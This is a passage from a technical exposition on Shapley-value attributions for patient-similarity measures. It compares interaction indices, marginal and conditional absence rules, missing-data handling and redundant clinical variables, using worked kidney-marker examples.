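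Some critics use "additivity" to mean the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the total. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that this constraint can distort importance when variables interact. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect importance to add up when they do, and questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. This objection is harder to answer because, in the joint laboratory measure, the two shares of 4 add up to 8, but adding or removing a match always changes the score by 0 or 8, never by 4.

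In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer and colleagues object that the axioms make a variable's share an average over many submodels, when someone choosing variables for a model wants to know what it adds to the ones already chosen. They use small invented games to show that this averaging can lead to poor choices of variables. A clinician comparing complete records has a similar problem, because much of each share comes from coalitions in which a program has replaced most of a case's values.

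Kumar and colleagues also discuss a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, temperature is the better explanation according to the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument, since neither mutation was necessary by itself. In a game whose value is 1 if the wings are long and 0 otherwise, temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This ranking agrees with Lipton's, but the shares don't show that the beetle would still have long wings with only one of the mutations.

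Kumar and colleagues concede that dropping additivity can make explanations of simple measures worse. One alternative they consider splits the total equally among the non-null players. For the fourth-ranked patient in the SupportPrim PT calculation, this would give each of the five variables 2.72 points, although mental distress added 6.4 and pain sites only 1.2.

Additivity is also useful in practice. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a classifier tested on two datasets, where each share for the pooled data is the sum of the corresponding shares for the separate datasets. For a ranked list, linearity means that averaging the attributions of the top ten cases gives exactly the attribution of their average distance.

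Replacing the additivity axiom would not necessarily change the shares. Young's theorem derives the Shapley value without additivity. A condition called balanced contributions also leads to the Shapley value, and Fryer and colleagues present it as a substitute for additivity, symmetry and the null-player axiom together. It requires that, for any two players, each loses the same amount if the other leaves. In the grant example, the university hospital's share falls from 19 to 15 if the clinic leaves, and the clinic's share falls from 4 to 0 if the hospital leaves, so each loses 4. Both alternatives still split joint payoffs equally, so a better remedy for interactions is to report them separately.

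### Giving pairs their own numbers

An interaction index gives numbers to groups of variables, usually pairs, as well as to single variables. Most indices start from the joint effect of a pair when the members of some coalition T are already present:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The interaction between two variables is the change in one variable's marginal contribution when the other joins. This change can be averaged over coalitions in more than one way. Extending the four Shapley axioms to pairs does not determine which average to use, because several indices satisfy the extended axioms, so each proposal adds or replaces a condition.

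The Shapley interaction index treats a pair of variables as a single player and averages their joint effect over random orders. Single variables keep their ordinary Shapley values. These already add up to the total, so including the pair values usually makes the sum too high or too low.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restored efficiency. When the index stops at pairs, it credits each variable only with what it contributes alone and divides everything else among the pairs. A dividend created by three variables is split equally among the three pairs they form. An added condition keeps the effects of larger groups out of the single-variable numbers.

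*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) assigns a number to each variable and each pair of variables so that the sums within coalitions fit the payoffs of all coalitions as closely as possible. It weights the coalitions as Kernel SHAP does and fits the empty and full coalitions exactly.

The indices disagree when three or more variables interact. Suppose a similarity measure gives 1 point for each of three matches and 12 more if all three match, for a total of 15.

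| Index | Each variable | Each pair | Sum of all six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a model of this form to argue that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. Here its pair numbers add up to 18, although the joint effect is only 12. One can restore the total by subtracting half of each pair number from the variables' Shapley values, but that leaves each match with −1, although it earns 1 point alone. (For an extra payoff of c, their paper gives this number as 1 − c/3, but their formula yields 1 − c/6.)

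Faith-Shap also gives each match −1, because it is designed to fit payoffs well across coalitions. Its predictions are off by 2 points for every coalition of one or two matches. Shapley-Taylor's predictions are exact for one match, but for two matches they give 6 points instead of 2.

Tsai and colleagues use an 11-person game to criticise Shapley-Taylor. One person alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 per person minus 0.2 per pair, since two people may fail to cooperate. All 11 together earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, while Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule.

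A different example favours Shapley-Taylor. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of three findings. A measure could likewise give 1 point when at least two of three findings match. The Shapley interaction index is then zero for every pair, because it averages the pair's joint effect, which is +1 if the third finding doesn't match and −1 if it does. Dhamdhere and colleagues call such a result unexpected, since the rule consists entirely of interaction. Faith-Shap also gives each pair zero, and it gives each finding 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each finding zero, which correctly indicates that no finding adds to the score alone.

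Shapley-Taylor therefore suits readers who want to know how much a match on one variable adds to the score by itself, and Faith-Shap suits those who want to predict scores after several values change. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) uses Shapley-Taylor to separate each clinical variable's own effect from its pair effects. Adding half of each of a variable's pair effects to its own effect gives its Shapley value, so a program can show the short list of Shapley values first and the pair effects on request.

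### Why creatinine's own effect can be 12 or 16

A quadratic distance has only pairwise interactions, because the dividends of larger groups are zero. For case A, the dividends are 12 for creatinine, 3 for urea, 0 for age and −8 for creatinine and urea together. These four numbers determine the squared distance for any coalition, and all three indices give the pair a value of −8.

Published conventions still give different values for creatinine's own effect. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser arrange the effects in a square table with a row and a column for each variable. Each variable's own effect goes on the diagonal, and each row must add up to that variable's Shapley value, which is 8 for creatinine and −1 for urea. The pair effect appears twice, once in each variable's row. One convention enters half of it each time, while Mayrhofer and Filzmoser enter all of it, so the own effects must differ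 to keep the row totals the same.

| Entry for case A | Half the pair effect in each row | Whole pair effect in each row |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine's own effect | 12 | 16 |
| Creatinine with urea | −4 | −8 |
| Urea with creatinine | −4 | −8 |
| Urea's own effect | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

With −8 in creatinine's row, creatinine's own effect must be 16 for the row to add up to 8. Both tables have the right total, but 12 is easier to interpret. It is the squared distance that case A would have if only its creatinine differed from the query patient's, whereas no coalition of case A's variables gives 16. The 16 also depends on urea. For case B, whose creatinine differs by the same two units, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's convention gives an own effect of 20, while the halved convention gives 12 again.

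The sign of the pair effect is also informative. If a case's creatinine and urea are both one unit above the query patient's, the own effects are 3 and 3 and the pair effect is −4, so the squared distance is 2. If urea is instead one unit below, the pair effect is +4 and the squared distance is 10. A large positive pair effect can therefore point to an unusual combination of values that look unremarkable separately.

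Showing pairs also corrects a misleading number in the comparison of cases A and B. The two cases have identical creatinine, but subtracting case A's Shapley values from case B's gave creatinine −4. Subtracting the dividends instead gives creatinine 0, urea +9, age +1 and the creatinine–urea pair −8. The −4 was creatinine's half of the change in the pair effect. Swapping case B's values into case A produces no pair effect here.

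### Matching parts of two records

A pair of interacting variables can also include one from each patient's record. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) argues that attributions to single inputs are not enough for similarity models, because the score comes from multiplying two embeddings. Masking can still give each variable its own share of the score, but these shares do not show which part of one record matches which part of the other.

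Hamilton and colleagues address this by making the parts of both items players:

v(S) = d(mask(x, S), mask(y, S))

They then calculate a Shapley-Taylor index for each pair of parts, one from each item. Their example is two photographs of people playing with dogs in different arrangements. A map of important pixels would highlight the people and dogs in both photographs, but the pairwise indices can also link each person and dog to its counterpart in the other photograph.

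The same method works for patients. In the earlier example, the query patient's creatinine is one unit above the population average and the case's is three units above, giving a squared distance of 12. With population averages as stand-ins, the dividend of the two creatinine values is 12 − 3 − 27 = −18, where 3 and 27 are the squared distances with only the query patient's value or only the case's present. The dividend is negative because both values are above average, which makes the squared distance between the patients 18 less than the sum of those two separate distances.

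Hamilton and colleagues tested their pair attributions by picking an object in one image, using the explanation to find its counterpart in the other, hiding everything else and measuring the remaining similarity. On four image networks, their extension of SHAP scored between 0.54 and 0.77, compared with 0.48 to 0.74 for an extension of an earlier image-search method. They also fitted all the pair attributions with one regression, which needed about a tenth as many evaluations as estimating each pair separately.

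*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to models that compare two texts. The method measures how each text's embedding responds to its input along a path from a reference text, then multiplies the two texts' responses. This gives a table with one text's words as rows and the other's as columns, and the entries add up to the similarity score. In one example, the table correctly linked "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

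However, the method requires changing the model. The reference must have a similarity of zero to every text, so Möller and colleagues shifted the embeddings, replaced cosine similarity with an unnormalised product, and retrained the model. The best adjusted model's correlation with human similarity ratings, using cosine similarity, was 85.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. The loss is small, but a hospital would have to use the adjusted model for its rankings too, because otherwise the explanation would describe a different system from the one that produced the list.

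FIxLIP, a 2025 method by Baniecki and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It masks parts of an image and its caption and fits a number to each part and each pair of parts. For one image, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" to a patch containing the word "dollar", so the similarity score was high for a bad reason. Two clinical notes could likewise match because they share a word that means something different in each, and a list of important words from each note might not expose the mistake.

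They also combined pictures of up to four objects with captions naming the objects, and measured how much of each explanation linked words to the right pictures and away from the wrong ones. Random attributions would score 0.25. Ordinary Shapley values fell from 0.70 with one object to 0.37 with four, while Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86. A gap was likely, because a list of single shares can't show which word belongs to which picture. The test shows that the pair numbers contain this information, but not that people can use it. Rymarski and colleagues applied the same approach to medical images and their captions in 2026, but none of these tests used a system that retrieves similar patients.

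### The cost of showing pairs

A measure with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of variables, so 20 variables form 190 pairs, and SupportPrim PT's 29 would form 406. If the program treats the two patients' values as separate players, 29 variables become 58 players, which form 1,653 pairs. One model that Baniecki and colleagues study divides an image and a caption into 226 parts, which form 25,425 pairs.

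Many of these numbers may be zero. A weighted sum has no pair effects when both patients share one player per variable, and in the kidney distance only one of the three pairs has an effect. For larger models, Baniecki and colleagues suggest calculating pairs only among the parts with the largest individual shares. Keeping 72 parts leaves 2,556 pairs. But this filter can miss interactions. In the pulse-pressure example, both variables have a share of zero, so the filter would discard the pair that explains the result.

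Calculating every pair and showing only the largest is safer, but it can still mislead. In 1,000 comparisons of two sentences, Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Large positive and negative effects often cancelled out, so the sum of the top pairs could be far from the actual score. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs. If a patient similarity measure with 20 variables behaved the same way, a reliable display would need about 148 of its 190 pairs.

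## What it means for a clinical variable to be absent

Shapley values compare what a group achieves with and without each member, such as a hospital that could stay out of a joint grant application. A patient always has a creatinine level, so nobody can observe how similar two patients would be if one of them had none. A program has to simulate the absence by replacing the patient's creatinine value with another number, and researchers disagree about which number to use.

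### Three absence rules

Let f(x) be the output to be explained, such as the distance of case x from a fixed query patient. S is the coalition of present variables, and T is the set of absent ones. The case keeps its own values x_S for the present variables. The rules differ in where the values for T come from:

- Reference rule: v(S) = f(x_S, r_T), where r is one chosen reference, such as the query patient, another case or the average patient.
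- Marginal rule: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_T)], where X is a patient drawn at random from the population and E is the average over all such draws.
- Conditional rule: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_T) | X_S = x_S], the same average taken only over patients who share the case's values for the present variables.

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".

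Most of the earlier calculations used the reference rule, with the query patient or a competing case as the reference. The marginal rule averages the reference-rule payoffs over every patient who could serve as the reference, so by additivity its shares are the averages of the reference-rule shares.

If the variables are independent, the present values give no information about the absent ones, so drawing only from patients who share the present values changes nothing, and the marginal and conditional rules give the same payoffs. If the output is also a weighted sum of the variables, the reference rule gives those payoffs too when the reference is the average patient. It does not give the same payoffs when the output is a squared distance. The average patient may match the query patient exactly, at a distance of zero, while individual patients differ from the query patient, which makes the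 average of their squared distances greater than zero.

### An unused variable with a share of 0.4

Suppose a score equals a patient's standardised creatinine, so the average patient scores 0 and a patient one standard deviation above the mean scores 1. Urea, also standardised, has a correlation of 0.8 with creatinine, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. The score does not use urea. One patient is one standard deviation above the mean on both.

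| Variables present | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 1 | 1 |
| Urea | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (creatinine, urea) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The rules differ only when urea is the only variable present. The marginal rule then draws creatinine from the whole population, where it averages 0. The conditional rule draws it from patients whose urea is one standard deviation above the mean, and their creatinine averages 0.8. Under the conditional rule, urea therefore contributes 0.8 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.4.

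The null-player axiom holds in both games. Under the marginal rule, urea never changes a payoff, so its share must be 0. Under the conditional rule, adding urea to the empty coalition raises the payoff from 0 to 0.8, so urea is not a null player and the axiom does not require its share to be 0. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a separate axiom about the score's formula. Only that axiom would guarantee that an unused variable gets no credit, and the conditional rule violates it.

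*Null importance* (2026) notes that a variable can add nothing once all the others are available and still contribute to smaller coalitions, which gives it a nonzero Shapley value. Urea is an example in the table.

The conditional shares also depend on urea's value, although the score does not. If the same case had a urea three standard deviations above the mean, urea alone would predict a creatinine of 2.4. The shares would be 1.2 for urea and −0.2 for creatinine, so creatinine would appear to lower an above-average score even though it is the only variable in the formula.

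### The argument for the marginal rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the best-known defence of the marginal rule in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They first assume that an attribution explains an algorithm. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the patient's body, so the paper distinguishes a patient's true creatinine from the number entered in the creatinine field.

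The second premise is that we learn what a field does by setting it to a value and seeing how the output changes. Setting the creatinine field leaves the urea field unchanged, but observing a high creatinine makes a high urea more likely, so a change in the average output could be due to urea. The marginal rule describes setting a field, and the conditional rule describes observing one. If both premises are right, the marginal rule follows.

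In one example, two yes/no variables always have the same value, and the model outputs the first. For a patient with the value 1, the output is half a point above average, and the conditional rule gives each variable a quarter of a point. Because the shares are equal, they do not show that the model uses only the first variable.

Lundberg and Lee defined their payoff with the conditional rule and approximated it with the marginal rule by assuming that the variables were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule, which ordinary SHAP software uses, is the correct one, and that approximating the conditional rule more closely makes the attributions worse.

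Some mismatches between the axioms and the formula remain whichever rule is chosen. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example by Sundararajan and Najmi in which a model adds two independent variables. A clinical equivalent is a score that gives one point for each of two independent findings, one present in 10% of patients and the other in 50%. A patient with both findings scores 2, against an average of 0.6. The rare finding is credited with 0.9 and the common one with 0.5, although the formula treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value does more to explain why this patient is unusual, and that the two findings are not interchangeable in the game.

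### The argument for respecting dependence

The marginal rule can produce patients who could not exist. If it combines one patient's systolic blood pressure of 95 with another's diastolic pressure of 110, the resulting record has a lower pressure during the heartbeat than between beats. Less extreme mixtures are common. In the creatinine example, the rule pairs the case's high creatinine with a urea at least one standard deviation below the mean in about 16% of draws, whereas about one in 700 real patients with that creatinine has a urea that low.

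These mixtures do no harm to a score that ignores urea, but they matter more when a model has learned from real patients. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a neural network's output for such an input is uncontrolled because training did not determine it. Averaging many such outputs does not make them informative about the patient whose record is being explained.

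One test used 10,000 artificial records with 20 variables each. In a normal record, the values were all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of the records, the first five were near 0 and the rest near 1, or the reverse. A program detected these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation would give the five largest shares to the first five variables. Under the marginal rule, about a quarter of explanations failed to do this when the values had very little noise, and about two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often. The marginal rule had mixed values from different records, which created new outliers among the altered records.

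The test is relevant to distances because they also respond to unusual combinations of values. But it favours the conditional rule, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data and could draw from it directly, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it.

Frye and colleagues' second argument concerns models that behave alike on real data. They trained a network on US census records to predict income, then fine-tuned it so that changing the recorded sex hardly affected the prediction. The two networks gave the same prediction for more than 98.5% of the records. Under the marginal rule, the importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional rule gave similar explanations for both networks. They conclude that the marginal rule can hide a dependence on sex, because other variables can carry the same information.

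Janzing and colleagues' premises lead to another reading of the zero marginal share for sex. The new network does not respond to the sex field, and an attribution of the algorithm should reflect this. The marginal share cannot show whether the network still treats men and women differently.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want a coalition's payoff to resemble the model's output when only the coalition's values are known. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. On this premise, urea deserves credit in the creatinine example because a person who knows only the urea result can predict a score of 0.8.

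Both sides ran simulations with linear models and normally distributed variables, but they reached opposite results because they measured errors against different values. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional Shapley values and found that the ordinary marginal version of Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues used each coefficient times the variable's distance from its mean, which is the marginal answer, and found the marginal version more accurate. The experiments show how well software computes each quantity, but not which quantity a user should want.

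### Estimating the conditional rule

The marginal rule needs only a sample of past patients. The conditional rule needs a distribution of the absent variables for every coalition, and the number of past patients who share the present values falls quickly as the coalition grows. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, while the SupportPrim PT case base held 105 patients.

Exact matching fails when values are so precise that no two patients in the case base have the same value for any variable, as can happen with laboratory results such as creatinine. Matching on even one variable then returns only the case itself, so every coalition except the empty one has the full score as its payoff. Each variable therefore gets an equal share, including variables that the similarity measure never uses. These shares satisfy all the axioms but reflect only the lack of matching patients.

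Aas and colleagues offer several ways around this. One assumes that the variables are jointly normal, which gives a formula for the absent values. Another keeps the actual distribution of each variable and models only their dependence as normal. A third uses every past patient but gives more weight to those who resemble the case on the present variables. The weight for patient i is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2σ²)

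where Dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance on the present variables, with its square divided by their number. The parameter σ determines how quickly the weight falls as patients become less alike.

In a similar-patient system, explaining one similarity measure therefore requires a second, which determines which past patients may supply the absent values. The second measure's settings affect the shares. A very large σ gives all patients nearly equal weight, which results in the marginal rule, while a very small σ lets the nearest patients dominate and makes the estimates unstable. Aas and colleagues found that weighting worked well for coalitions of up to about three variables but that the two methods based on normal distributions did better for larger ones, so they also combined the approaches.

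Frye and colleagues used neural networks instead. One learns to generate the absent values, and its draws can be used for many models. The other learns the payoffs directly from partly hidden records. On ten yes/no variables about drug use, where exact conditional averages were available as a check, the prediction error was 0.0441 for direct learning, 0.0536 for generated values and 0.0634 for the marginal rule. The best possible error was 0.0436.

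Direct learning also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model, but it has to be repeated for each new model. This is inconvenient for ranked lists because each query patient defines a different distance function. A hospital would need to retrain the network for every query patient or train one that also takes the query patient's record as input. The generating network needs neither, but it is somewhat less accurate.

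Recent work has not removed the difficulty. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional methods inherit the errors of whatever model estimates the distribution. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, developed confidence intervals for a variable's conditional importance across a whole population. With 500 records and independent variables, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. For two variables with a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for such pairs. The conditional and marginal rules differ most when variables are strongly correlated, which is also when the conditional rule is hardest to estimate.

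### Choosing the rule by its purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the use. They recommend the marginal rule for learning how a particular model behaves and the conditional rule for learning about relationships in the data.

Their example of the first kind is a bank's loan model. For each applicant, they replaced the variables with their average values one at a time, starting with the variable with the largest share. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ordered the variables by marginal share. This was guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds of default, and in such a model a variable's marginal share is exactly the change from replacing it with its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the rule means more than it tests whether the rule is useful. Applicants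 also cannot usually change one variable without changing others.

Their example of the second kind is a search for genes that affect a drug's action in leukaemia. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the drug response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. The conditional rule found more of the 40 than the marginal rule did, because it also credited genes that the fitted model had left out in favour of correlated ones. A model that spread its weights over correlated genes did about as well with the marginal rule. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional shares took six hours. Interpreting credit that is split among redundant variables is a separate problem.

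Chen and colleagues also show that the conditional shares depend on which unused variables are included as players. They trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it as a player, it received credit under the conditional rule and the other variables' shares tended to shrink. A hospital database may hold hundreds of variables that a similarity measure does not use. Under the conditional rule, someone has to decide which of them may receive a share, and the measure's formula does not help with that decision.

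Authors still disagree in 2026, even about which rule is the usual one. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal rule has become dominant and that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, says the conditional rule has become standard. The first claim describes the software better. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule by default, and according to Gnasso, so do recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP also has an option that follows the paths of the training data through the trees. In Frye and colleagues' drug-use data, this option's results roughly followed the marginal ones, although it may look like the conditional rule.

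Gnasso calls the choice between the two rules "not a settled matter" and treats them as estimates of different quantities. In one simulation, which resembles the creatinine example, a model does not use a variable that has a correlation of 0.8 with one it does use. The unused variable's conditional importance is 1.28 and its marginal importance is exactly 0. Each method estimated its own quantity correctly. In 60 repetitions, the conditional method found the variable important every time, while the marginal method did so in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

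Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that two attributions can be compared as evidence about a model only if they use the same absence rule. *FADO* (2026) adds that neither rule measures what would happen if someone changed a variable in the real world. Janzing and colleagues' argument is about a model's inputs, which they treat as unconnected. Causal rules, such as the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), try to include the real connections, but they require assumptions about what causes what.

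Chen and colleagues' position is the most convincing of the four, because each of the other arguments supports its rule only for the question it starts from. A clinician who asks why the system listed a case is asking about the system, so the reference or marginal rule fits. An auditor who suspects that a measure sorts patients by sex, even though it has no field for sex, is asking what information the scores carry. The conditional rule can help there, although Chen and colleagues point out that a simple check of correlations may reveal the same thing.

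### The three rules applied to a distance

The kidney example shows how much the rule matters when a measure uses both correlated variables. Suppose the query patient is average on creatinine, urea and age, and the population is jointly normal with the covariances used in the distance. The first three rows of the table split case A's squared distance of 7 among the variables. The last three split case A's lead over case B in the same way, by subtracting one case's shares from the other's.

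| Quantity and rule | Creatinine | Urea | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, reference (query patient) | 8 | −1 | 0 | 7 |
| Case A, marginal | 7 | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| Case A, conditional | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| B minus A, reference | −4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B minus A, marginal | −4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B minus A, conditional | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The totals for case A differ because the baselines differ. Under the reference rule, the empty coalition is a perfect match at distance 0. Under the other two rules, it is a random patient, whose squared distance averages 3. Case A matches the query patient's age exactly, while a random patient's age would add 1 to the squared distance on average, so age has a share of −1 under these two rules and 0 under the reference rule.

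Creatinine's share is smaller under the conditional rule because that rule draws urea values that usually accompany a creatinine like case A's. With only creatinine present, the average squared distance from the query patient is then 8.7. The marginal rule draws urea at random, which raises the average to 14.8, about twice that of the real case. The reference rule sets urea to the query patient's value and gives 12, but only about 1% of patients with case A's creatinine have a urea that low or lower. The reference and marginal rules combine values from different patients into a mixture that is further from the query patient than case A really is, and they attribute much of that extra distance to creatinine.

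Urea's conditional share is 0, even though the formula uses urea and its value differs from the query patient's. Learning urea first raises the expected squared distance by 2/3, because the value is further from average than a typical patient's. Learning it after creatinine lowers the expected squared distance by the same amount, because the value is closer than usual to what creatinine predicts. A variable's conditional share therefore doesn't show whether the formula uses it, since an unused variable can also get a nonzero share.

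For case B, the marginal and conditional rules both give 3 to creatinine, 3 to urea and 0 to age. Sarpong and Commey state that the two rules give different Shapley values whenever the variables are not independent. That is too strong, since here creatinine and urea are interchangeable under either rule and the total divided between them is the same. Agreement between the rules for one case is therefore no evidence that the variables are independent.

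In the comparison of A and B, the marginal and reference rows are identical. With an average query patient, switching from one rule to the other subtracts the same amount from a variable's share in every case, so the amount cancels when one case is subtracted from another. The conditional rule changes creatinine's share from −4 to −2, which is still not 0 even though the two cases have the same creatinine. Swapping case B's values into case A still gives 0, 1 and 1.

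Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting a model in terms of independent factors. For the kidney distance, this means replacing urea with the amount by which it differs from the value expected for the patient's creatinine. The squared distance becomes a sum of three separate terms:

d² = c²/0.6 + 3(u − 2c/3)² + a²

Case A's terms are 6.67, 0.33 and 0, and case B's are 6.67, 1.33 and 1. No term is negative, the marginal and conditional rules agree, and the lead divides into 0, 1 and 1, as it does with swapping. A clinician could read the second term as "urea out of line with creatinine". But the rewriting could also start with urea and measure creatinine against the value expected for that urea, which divides the lead into −4 for creatinine, 5 for urea and 1 for age. The correlation doesn't determine which variable comes first, so someone has to decide.

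Frye and colleagues' objection to implausible mixtures applies fully to embeddings. If a program explained a child's embedding at Great Ormond Street by filling in absent parts of the record from other children, it could combine a newborn's weight with a teenager's medication. The objection is weaker for a weighted sum such as the SupportPrim PT score, because an implausible combination cannot change any variable's contribution.

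Computing the attributions also requires choosing which patients to draw absent values from. In the Norwegian spine system, drawing them from the whole registry would compare a retrieved case with patients whose sex or age rules them out of the list. Drawing them from eligible patients fits the clinician's question better, and it makes sex a null player in the attribution of any score within the list. Hu and colleagues face a similar choice in Pref-SHAP. Their conditional rule draws each item's absent values separately, given that item's present values, and assumes that the two items being compared are independent draws from the population. That assumption would need to be checked for two cases at the top of the same list, since both are there because they resemble the query patient.

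Ease of understanding may favor a different way of handling absent variables. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws each absent variable separately, ignoring even the correlations among the absent ones. In the kidney example, this would raise the baseline from 3 to 4.6. That is the average squared distance in a population where creatinine and urea are unrelated, and no hospital treats such a population.

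### Tests that were never ordered

In all these games, the case has a creatinine result and the program temporarily ignores it. In a real record, the result may be missing because nobody ordered the test, which can itself be informative. Clinicians tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis or shock, so a patient without a lactate result may be less ill than one with an average result.

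The similarity measure already handles missing results, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. It may fill in a number, leave the variable out or treat "not measured" as a value. A Shapley explanation adds a separate absence rule. If a program simulates absence by deleting the result and letting the measure apply its missing-data procedure, the question changes to what the score would be if nobody had ordered the test.

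Deleting a variable can create interactions in a weighted sum that had none. Suppose that a similarity measure drops missing variables and divides by the weights that remain. Each deletion would change the divisor, so the effect of deleting one variable would depend on which others had been deleted. In the SupportPrim PT calculation, the runner-up counts as fully similar to the query patient on mental distress. Deleting that value would lower the runner-up's score from 0.87 to 0.80, while replacing it with the query patient's value would leave the score unchanged.

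Frye and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of absence in their networks. They mark each hidden value with −1, which never occurs in their data, and train the networks to treat it as unknown. A similarity measure without this training would treat −1 as a strange but real laboratory result.

The value a system fills in for a missing result can decide a case's rank even when that variable's attribution is zero. In the kidney example, a third case might have creatinine two units above the query patient's, the same age and no urea result. If the system fills in the population average for urea, the squared distance is 12 and the case ranks below both A and B. If it fills in the urea expected for that creatinine, 1.33 units above average, the squared distance is 6.67 and the case ranks first. With the query patient as reference, urea's share is 0 both times. The first filled-in value equals the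 query patient's, while with the second, the effect of the urea difference on its own cancels against half of its joint effect with creatinine. Unless the display also marked the value as missing, a clinician who saw "urea 0" would have no reason to suspect that the choice of filled-in value had moved the case from last place to first.

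## Redundant variables, divided credit and unstable order

Hospital records often hold several measurements of one condition. Creatinine, urea and cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also clear, all tend to rise when kidney function falls. In a simplified example, any one of these markers fully reveals a patient's kidney function, so a second adds nothing. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it contains any kidney marker, plus 1 if it contains age. The conditional rule can produce a payoff like this because it infers absent markers from those present.

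Age adds 1 whenever it joins the coalition. A kidney marker adds 1 only if it joins before the other two kidney markers, which happens in a third of all orders. Age therefore gets a Shapley value of 1 and each marker gets 1/3. A list sorted by Shapley value puts age first, although kidney function accounts for half of the total of 2.

The symmetry axiom holds here, but it requires equal credit among the markers, not between kidney function and age, because kidney function isn't itself a player. The more markers a laboratory reports, the less credit each one gets. With ten markers, age would get a credit of 1 and each marker 0.1.

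Real kidney data show a similar effect. In three of the models in *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, the top variable was the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. When the researchers removed it and retrained the models, creatinine took first place in all three. Creatinine had ranked lower in the original lists because it overlapped with the filtration rate, not because it lacked information. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, describe the general pattern, in which informative variables that depend on one another fall in the ranking while less useful independent ones rise.

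Other ways of scoring the variables give different answers in the kidney-marker game.

| Score | Each kidney marker | Age | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the variable leaves the full coalition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest marginal contribution to any coalition | 1 | 1 | 4 |

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) proposes scoring each variable by its largest marginal contribution, because copying a variable doesn't change that score. In the paper's example, an outcome occurs when one factor is present together with at least one of two others. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the first factor and 0.15 for each of the others. When three copies of the first factor are added, it and its copies each get 0.15, and the other two factors each get 0.18. A scientist who measures many proteins related to one suspected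 disease mechanism would lower each protein's Shapley value in the same way.

The score is meant for studying a disease, not for explaining a model, and it does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. It also requires that adding a variable never lowers the payoff, which is false for the kidney distance.

### Grouped players and the Owen value

A simpler fix is to treat the three kidney markers as one player, kidney function. The markers then join a coalition together or not at all, and kidney function and age each get a Shapley value of 1.

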